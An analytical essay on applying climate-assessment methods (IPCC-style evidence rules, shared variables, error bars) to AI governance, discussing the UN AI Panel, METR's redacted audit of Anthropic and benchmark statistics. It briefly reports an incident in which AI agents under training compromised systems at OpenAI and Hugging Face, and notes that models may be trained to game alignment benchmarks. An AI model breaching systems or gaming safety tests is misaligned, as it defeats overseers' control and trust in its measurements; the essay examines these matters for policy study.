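# Whether AI Governance Could Adopt the Methods of Climate Science Assessments

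## What a climate assessment does, and which bodies now assess AI

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. Its authors do no new research. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate research since 1988. IPCC authors give measured and projected values with error bars, use words with fixed meanings to state how sure they are, and work from scenarios that many research groups share.

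Assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) began much later. The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025, and its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel, 2026) published a preliminary report that July. People who want more of this work often call for an "IPCC for AI". Some mean a new international body built like the IPCC. Others mean that whoever assesses AI should use the IPCC's working methods, much of which can be done without a new body.

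### Assessment, research, advice and regulation

The arrangement is older than climate policy. In 1955 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, known as UNSCEAR. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the template for later panels. The committee's experts evaluate where ionising radiation comes from, how much of it people receive and what it does to them. They don't set standards, but the International Atomic Energy Agency and other regulators use their findings to write them. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with keeping the committee trusted through decades of geopolitical tension. The separation helps because a government that dislikes a safety standard can oppose it without having to dispute the science.

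Assessment also differs from research in that assessors weigh evidence others have produced. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides the work into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. A synthesis gathers what is known and records where experts already agree. Forming a consensus requires experts who disagree to meet, usually more than once, until they either agree or can record where they still disagree. For AI, Bommasani finds many sources of evidence, a few attempts at synthesis and no established process for forming consensus. IPCC authors synthesise evidence and form a consensus in the same document, which is one reason their reports take years.

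Advice differs from assessment because an adviser recommends a course of action. The UN has had both kinds of body for AI. The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, convened in 2023, finished its work in 2024 with a report recommending that the UN create a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members of the resulting panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

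### How the IPCC is built

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC. Its members are 195 governments, whose delegates meet in plenary sessions at least once a year. According to the IPCC, the delegates decide by consensus at these sessions on the budget, the procedures and the outline of each report. They also elect a Bureau, which guides the scientific and technical work.

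Hundreds of scientists volunteer as lead authors, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), and they recruit hundreds more to contribute in particular specialties. Thousands of other experts review the drafts. The authors belong to three working groups. The first covers the physical science of the climate, the second the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and the third mitigation, which means limiting climate change, chiefly by cutting emissions. A separate task force writes the guidelines countries use to count their greenhouse gases. A full assessment normally has four parts, one from each working group and a Synthesis Report. The seventh round of assessment began in July 2023. The long chapters come with a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line.

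A climate assessment should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Authors may describe how the climate would change under different scenarios, what risks would follow and what the possible responses would imply, but they may not tell a government which response to choose. The rule was less clear-cut at the start, when the founding mandate, as Bommasani quotes it, asked for "a comprehensive review and recommendations" and for elements that a future climate convention might include. Both of the AI bodies have adopted the later, stricter rule.

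### The two bodies that assess AI

Both bodies deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, from writing text to programming. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Much of what outsiders know about their abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by mid-2026.

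The *International AI Safety Report* began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the UK government, with support from 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the beginning and led a team of more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, as do senior academics, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide what to include, and none of these reviewers has a veto. The report makes no policy recommendations.

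The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the second, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. Such a choice is not purely technical, because what a report leaves out can steer its readers even if it recommends nothing. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that when the team circulated an interim version in 2024, the Irish member of the advisory panel put on record a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". They add that the report dealt only with risks, while many countries care as much or more about the benefits.

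The UN AI Panel has broader government backing and covers a broader subject, though its remit excludes military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025) created the panel, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel is to publish one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where the members see a need. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs.

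They then produced their preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It covers jobs, schools, farming, human rights and child safety as well as security. The members describe the text as "a broad consensus" and say that none of them has to endorse every point, which is a much looser agreement than the IPCC's sentence-by-sentence approval. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines an incident earlier in 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle comparable failures but, in keeping with the panel's rule, again makes no recommendations.

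The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance will discuss it at its next session, in New York that May. The General Assembly may also decide that year whether the panel continues.

The two efforts overlap more than their mandates suggest. Bengio leads one and helps lead the other. Two members of the UN AI Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several of its findings. Both documents also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can either act now on weak evidence or wait for evidence that may come too late. Agreement between the two documents therefore does not amount to two independent opinions.

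### Calls for an "IPCC for AI"

People wanted a shared scientific understanding of AI before chatbots made it urgent. Pouget and colleagues trace this goal to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the European Union that they date to 2018.

In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published a fuller plan in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The group included Bengio and other academics, as well as staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They divided the jobs that international bodies might do for AI among four model institutions. Three would separately set standards, spread access to the technology and carry out safety research. The fourth, an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, and they named the IPCC as a precedent for it. They expected that the commission would have little research on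 advanced AI to assess and would have to resist attempts to politicise its work.

A year later Pouget and colleagues, drawing on an expert workshop held in July 2024, argued that no single body could do what people were asking for. Governments will accept an assessment as a basis for action only if they help make it and it covers the topics each of them cares about, which takes years. An assessment that keeps up with frontier models has to be quick and narrow, and it has to draw on more than peer-reviewed papers because companies hold so much of the current information. The group therefore proposed two reports: a broad UN assessment on the IPCC pattern, produced every several years with governments involved throughout, and a yearly report on advanced AI by independent scientists, hosted elsewhere, perhaps at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They also cautioned that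 later bodies modelled on the IPCC had not gained its standing, and that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than the climate's and more entangled with national strategy.

Governments followed about half of this advice. The independent report continued, but at the UN they set up an expert panel with a yearly deadline and no assembly of governments above it, which is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They had feared that a scientist-led process within the UN would weaken the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments bring. The first fear looks unfounded so far, since the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. The second has more support. The United States objected when the UN moved to appoint the 40 members, and the Inquirer reported its representative as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international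 bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian regimes.

Bommasani, writing before the UN AI Panel existed, proposes instead that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, build consensus. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He would have it adopt the IPCC's procedure: open nominations, working groups that meet repeatedly, agreement by argument rather than by vote, and standard terms for the uncertainty that remains. AI companies fund much of the conference and fill many of its seats, which raises an obvious worry about conflicts of interest. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already manages such conflicts when it reviews papers. This reply is weak, because a sponsor has far more to lose from a consensus statement that regulators will use than from the rejection of a paper.

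### The institution and the method

An institution like the IPCC consists of member governments, a plenary, an elected leadership, a secretariat and a budget. The method is the set of rules a group of authors follows to turn studies into a finding with a stated degree of certainty. Either can exist without the other. The UN AI Panel began with a UN mandate and a geographically balanced membership. But the resolution did not specify how the panel should arrive at rules of procedure, as Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, the plenary settles such rules. Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS sets out detailed procedures without involving governments.

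The disputes also differ. The American complaint was about who holds authority over AI and how the UN had picked the 40 members, so it has no bearing on whether an author should report a range around a benchmark score.

Some parts of the method travel more easily than others. Any team of writers could adopt a fixed scale of confidence words tomorrow. Shared scenarios take more, because several research groups have to accept the same inputs, though they need no treaty to do it. Approval by governments plainly requires governments. It is also fair to doubt how much force the method keeps on its own. An IPCC finding carries weight in a negotiation partly because the delegates across the table have already accepted the sentence, and the same sentence from a conference or a company would not bind anyone in that way. That doubt weighs most on the later steps, where findings meet politics, and much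 less on the earlier ones, where authors are trying to get the evidence right. In roughly the order in which an assessment is made, the steps are these:

1. The authors settle what evidence may enter, and try to get hold of it.
2. They work out how far each measured value could be off.
3. They project those values forward, using models, past trends or the judgement of experts.
4. Research groups agree on common scenarios, so that their results can be combined.
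5. The authors word each finding by fixed scales of confidence and likelihood.
6. Outside experts review the drafts, and in the IPCC's case governments do too.
7. The authors bring the assessment up to date as the subject changes.
8. Legislators and regulators turn the graded findings into rules.

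## What evidence may enter, and who holds the data on AI

IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed papers, which other specialists check before a journal publishes them. Each working group sets a cut-off date for new papers, as the IPCC (2024) explains in its fact sheet *What literature does the IPCC assess?* For the Sixth Assessment Report, authors could use a paper only if a journal had accepted it by a date about one to three months before they completed their final draft. That assessment cited more than 66,000 sources.

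Journals leave gaps, especially on practical matters. The cost of a city's flood defences, or the results of a scheme to insulate houses, may appear only in a government or company report. IPCC authors may use such reports, as well as conference proceedings, but they have "a special responsibility" to check the quality and validity of what they cite. Reviewers of a draft can ask for copies of sources that are hard to obtain. The annex on the use of literature in the IPCC's procedures (2018) excludes blogs, social media, broadcasts and scientific results passed on privately.

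Authors can still rely on bad evidence. In 2007 an IPCC report stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Its authors had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated. The rules had allowed the authors to cite WWF, but nobody had traced the date to its origin. Peer review does not guarantee reliable evidence either. *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in a volume edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes it as variable in quality and without universal standards, yet still a "bedrock norm" on which the IPCC's scientific authority rests.

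### The records beneath the literature

Critics of a paper on global warming can usually download the measurements behind it. Thermometers at thousands of weather stations, and on ships and buoys, feed several global temperature records. NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the UK's Met Office each help to compile one. The international Argo programme keeps about 4,000 robotic floats drifting in the ocean. About every ten days, a typical float rises from a depth of 2,000 metres, measuring temperature and salinity on the way, and sends its readings to a satellite. Argo usually publishes them within a day.

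Climate data were not always so open. For years the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which helps produce the Met Office's temperature record, declined to release some of its station data because national weather services had supplied them under restrictions. Critics suspected manipulation, and their suspicion grew after someone stole and published the unit's emails in 2009. The unit released nearly all the remaining data in 2011. Around the same time, Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the existing records, and his colleagues at Berkeley Earth independently rebuilt the land temperature record and found much the same warming, which settled the matter better than any assurance from the unit could have.

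Climate scientists have also agreed on what to observe. The Global Climate Observing System, a programme sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization and other international bodies, maintains a list of 55 Essential Climate Variables, including sea level, soil moisture and near-surface air temperature. Each variable must matter for understanding the climate and be measurable worldwide at an affordable cost. Experts specify how often and how finely to measure each one, how much uncertainty is tolerable and how soon the data should be released. Coverage is still patchy, for example in parts of Africa and in the deep ocean, but scientists can use the list to identify what is missing.

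National emissions inventories are closer to the AI case, because the party responsible for the emissions also counts them. Governments report their emissions under the UN climate convention, using guidelines from the IPCC's inventory task force. In the simplest method, a government multiplies the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, the quantity of gas that each tonne gives off. More demanding methods use data from particular technologies or plants. Governments enter the results in common tables, and international expert teams review them.

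Deciding what to count can become a political dispute. TWN, the news service of the advocacy organisation Third World Network, describes "contentious talks" over which pollutants a further set of inventory guidelines should cover. The task force's co-chairs had to explain their selection, which they had derived from a table in the last assessment. Some wording on fine particles was in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed.

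The inventories allow for business secrets. If only one plant in a country makes a certain chemical, its published emissions could reveal how much it produces. The government may then write "C", for confidential, in that cell and include the amount in a larger total. Expert reviewers can ask to see the figure under confidentiality rules. Anyone with the right instruments can also sample the air, which provides a check that no government controls. Aircraft and satellites have repeatedly detected more methane over oil and gas fields than official inventories implied.

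### What the AI assessments admit

For the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's team accepts sources that have not been peer reviewed. The writers judge a source by how original its contribution is, how much impact it has had among researchers and how transparent it is about its methods. In a notice titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK government adds that the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and that the report may record dissenting views.

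This looser rule makes sense because AI researchers commonly post papers online months before anyone has reviewed them, and companies publish test results on the day they release a model. An assessor who waited for journal publication would mostly be describing models that newer ones had already replaced. But the substitute criteria have some weaknesses. A paper's impact may depend as much on the fame of the company behind it as on its merit. Transparency is a matter of degree, because a company can describe a test at length and still withhold the questions, the model's answers and the runs it chose not to report.

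The IPCC's rule for sources not published in journals would suit AI better than its rule for journal papers. It would require AI assessors to vouch for each company document they use and to let reviewers see any unpublished material behind a finding. A writing team could adopt this rule without anyone's permission, but would often need the company's cooperation to follow it.

### Companies hold most of the evidence

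The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "information asymmetry" between the companies that build frontier models and everyone else. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own products. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent parties assess, and concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

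According to the panel, 91% of the notable AI models released in 2025 came from the private sector. This figure measures who builds the models rather than who holds the evidence, but developers normally keep the training records and internal test results on their own computers. Because the figure counts a small specialised model the same as a frontier model, it probably understates how much of the most important data companies hold.

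Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. This lets outsiders repeat tests, but they may still not know what the developer trained the model on. Once people run their own copies, the developer can't see how they use them. The panel notes that companies have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. It also notes that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness. Checking that figure requires chat logs, which the public does not have.

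Poor usage data also limit research on jobs. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that institutions matter, which may well be right, but young Danes may also have used AI differently at work. Comparable usage figures from the two countries would help distinguish the two explanations.

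Outsiders know least about models that companies use internally and have not released. In the autumn of 2026, one outside group examined some of these models unusually closely but could publish only part of what it saw.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited it to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

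METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the company provided, which included measurements from successive stages of training, the computing power spent in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the gain.

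METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its terms of publication. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

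Readers therefore got a conclusion with only part of the argument. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers need that analysis to judge whether the doubling will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. This makes the loss more serious, because a second team is most useful where the evidence is ambiguous.

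A second document shows how a public version can differ from a private one. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect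 this.

In late November a committee of the UK House of Commons asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full report or the omitted information. White said the information was highly commercially sensitive and repeated that releasing it could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, adding that the company was still assessing this trade-off.

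Under the IPCC's rules, an author could cite METR's report as a non-journal source. But the author could not check the redacted evidence, and a reviewer who asked for it would presumably get the same answer as the committee. Both would have to trust METR. They would have some reason to, since according to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Still, an assessment that relies on one team's word should say so and express less certainty than if several teams had been able to examine the data.

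### A short list of variables

AI has nothing like the Essential Climate Variables. A first list could be very short, with four items that companies would report in a common form:

| Variable | What companies could report | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (computing power) | The amount used to train each model, and how the company divides its total between research, safety work and customers | Chip purchases, data-centre size and electricity use |
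| Evaluation results | Scores on agreed tests, and the date when staff first used each model | Repeating the tests on released models; auditors would have to test the others |
| Usage | Users and types of task, by country and sector | Surveys of workers and households |
| Incidents | What happened, how severe it was and how widely people were using the system | Reports from users, journalists and affected companies |

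Compute is the AI data closest to atmospheric data, which anyone can collect, because chips and power stations are hard to hide. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measurements that the company proposed in September 2026 and began reporting for itself: compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

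A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave "compute or training information" as an example of what the company could not share publicly. The two positions are compatible if a company publishes proportions and withholds the absolute amounts. But an assessor comparing companies needs the amounts too, since a tenth of one company's compute may exceed all of another's.

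The date when staff first used a model is easy to report and would be useful to outsiders. Brinsa considers it one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment because it places unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz similarly notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and then continued at the old pace, a reading that is hard to defend once internal models are included.

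In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the field is ready for verification. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. This is a strong objection to putting a "loss of control" score on the list, but a much weaker one to including compute or incidents, which people can already count. The climate list likewise includes a variable only once observers have a workable way to measure it.

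#### Access for auditors

Some information will remain too sensitive to publish, but companies could give it to vetted auditors. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026, promising a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, while Anthropic keeps the right to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

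Two changes would bring such arrangements closer to the practice of climate assessments. A second team with the same access could independently check METR's estimate, as Berkeley Earth did with the temperature record. Auditors could also use a standard mark for evidence they have seen but cannot publish, like the "C" for confidential data in an emissions table, and note how much the conclusion depends on it. METR's contract already allowed for most of this, and other auditors could ask for the same terms.

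#### Incident databases

The UN AI Panel points to two independent databases of AI incidents, one at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Such databases draw heavily on news coverage, so they tend to miss failures that the press never reported. A rising count may mean that AI systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested. Aviation investigators can divide accidents by flights or hours flown, but a comparable figure rarely exists for AI, which is one more reason to collect usage data alongside incidents.

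### What the law makes companies disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how much compute they used for training, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this category. The UN AI Panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category, will also have to report serious incidents.

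California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes more information public. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents.

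The two laws provide only patchy data on the four variables. European regulators can obtain compute figures, but these need not be made public. Californians can read summaries of risk evaluations, but no rule prescribes common tests. Incident reports go to officials first. Neither law requires regular reporting of usage figures.

SB 53 would probably not have made METR's missing evidence public either. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The European law comes closer to what an assessor needs, because it provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can ask the Commission to request information from a company on their behalf. The UN AI Panel has no such right under either law.

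### Trade secrecy and security

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than a plain appeal to trade secrecy. If other companies could learn from the evidence how to speed up their research, publishing it could bring forward the risks that METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders who cannot see the material cannot tell how much each motive mattered. An auditor who judged each redaction separately and published the verdicts would address part of this suspicion. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

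A separate objection is that every organisation holding sensitive data gives attackers another target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from earlier that year. In March attackers stole a key to public models and ran up charges on it. In May others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Auditors who work on a company's premises and equipment pose less of this risk because they need not take copies away. The objection hardly applies to a yearly table of compute shares and incident counts.

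Much of the sensitive information will also lose its value. A training method that gives a company an edge this year may be common knowledge within two years, and the company could then release what it had redacted. The evidence would be too old to guide decisions about current models, but other researchers could check whether the auditors had interpreted it correctly and decide how much to trust their next report.

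## Error bars on measurements of AI systems

An error bar includes only the causes of error that someone has thought of and estimated, so two numbers with equally narrow bars may differ greatly in reliability. Critics and rival research groups have spent decades testing the error bars on global temperature. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report put the average surface temperature of 2011–2020 at 1.09°C above that of 1850–1900, with a 90% range of 0.95 to 1.20°C.

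Part of that range is sampling error, because thermometers don't cover the whole globe. In the 1850s there were hardly any readings from the polar regions or the Southern Ocean. To estimate this error, researchers can take a recent period with good coverage, delete the data from every place that had no readings in the 1850s, and see how much the global average changes.

Instruments also add errors. Sailors used to haul up sea water in canvas buckets, and evaporation cooled the water before they read its temperature. Later crews measured the water entering the engine room, which the ship had warmed a little. These errors are systematic, meaning that each method pushes its readings in one direction, so taking more readings doesn't remove them. A switch from buckets to engine rooms can therefore look like a change in the climate. Scientists correct for these errors, but the corrections are uncertain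 too, so the Met Office and its partners publish their temperature record in 200 versions, each with a different plausible set of corrections.

A team can correct only the errors it knows about, so comparison between teams is important. During the 1990s, a satellite record from the University of Alabama in Huntsville showed almost no warming of the lower atmosphere, while thermometers on the ground showed clear warming. In 1998, researchers at Remote Sensing Systems found that the satellites were slowly losing height, which had produced a false cooling. In 2005, they found that the Alabama team had applied one of its corrections with the wrong sign. Averaging more readings from the same satellites would not have removed either error.

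### The margin of error on a test score

Researchers reporting AI test results had mostly just printed the highest score in bold. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, applied the statistics of polling and experiments to these tests. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, just as a poll samples voters. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool.

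If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a model that scores 60% on 300 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or 2.8 percentage points, and the interval is 60% plus or minus 5.5 points. If testers drew 300 new questions again and again and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the full pool.

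Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and some from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Testers can reduce the uncertainty from the model by asking each question several times. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, Miller calculates that asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the questions stay the same.

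#### Related questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for instance by asking several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of them wrong, so each additional question adds less information than an independent one would.

Suppose the 300 questions come in 60 groups of five, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, and the interval widens by a factor of √3, from 5.5 points to about 9.6. The test is only as precise as one with 100 unrelated questions.

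Grouping can have a larger effect on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for one of Anthropic's models was about three times as large once he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. On MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. The adjustment was only 10% on another reading test, RACE-H, so an assessor can't apply one standard correction to every benchmark. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same point to planning tests, where the number of separate sources matters as well as the number of problems.

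#### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model, B, scores 64% on the same 300 questions where model A scored 60%. Treating the scores as two separate polls gives a standard error for the difference of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. B's lead is therefore 4 points plus or minus 7.8, and B could easily be the worse model.

This method wastes information, because both models faced the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends comparing them question by question. The results might look like this:

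| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| A wrong | 42 | 78 | 120 |
| Total | 192 | 108 | 300 |

The models differ on only 72 questions, of which B wins 42 and A wins 30. The correlation between their results is about 0.5, and the interval for the lead shrinks to 4 points plus or minus 5.5, which still includes zero. If the models differed on just 36 questions, with B winning 24 and A winning 12, the correlation would be about 0.75 and the interval would be 4 points plus or minus 3.9. That interval just excludes zero, so B would be ahead by the usual standard.

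Testers can also run the calculation in advance to find out how large a test they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points with a correlation of 0.5, they would need 1,100 to 1,200 unrelated questions, far more than many benchmarks contain.

An assessor can calculate the simplest error bar from just a published score and the number of questions. Grouping and pairing require the results for each question, which companies often don't publish. The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report could therefore put a minimum error bar on almost any benchmark score they cite, and note that the true error bar may be wider.

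#### Small tests

Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that the method fails on small samples. The problem is growing because difficult questions are expensive to write, which limits the size of benchmarks. AIME, a mathematics competition that testers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems, and MLE Bench, a test of machine-learning skills, has 75.

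Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true ability, and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true ability 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The interval fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The term p(1 − p) is then zero, so the error bar is zero too, even though a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly may still get others wrong.

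They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Both take a line or two of code. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For a score of 60% on 300 questions, it is almost the same as Miller's interval, so assessors can use it for both small and large tests. Safety testers have the most to gain, since they often report that a model did nothing dangerous in a small number of trials. Even if a model has no failures in 20 trials, its failure rate could be as high as 16%.

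Few benchmark authors had used any of these methods by the time Miller wrote. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the practice was clearly rare.

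They also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even some of their questions, while 27.0% took at least some from whatever datasets were easy to get. Miller's formula assumes that questions are drawn at random from a pool, so its error bars are doubtful for a benchmark built from convenient datasets, because nobody has defined the pool they describe.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

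METR reports its best-known results as time horizons, which are given in hours rather than percentages. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. The agent usually takes much less time than the human.

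METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

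Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half.

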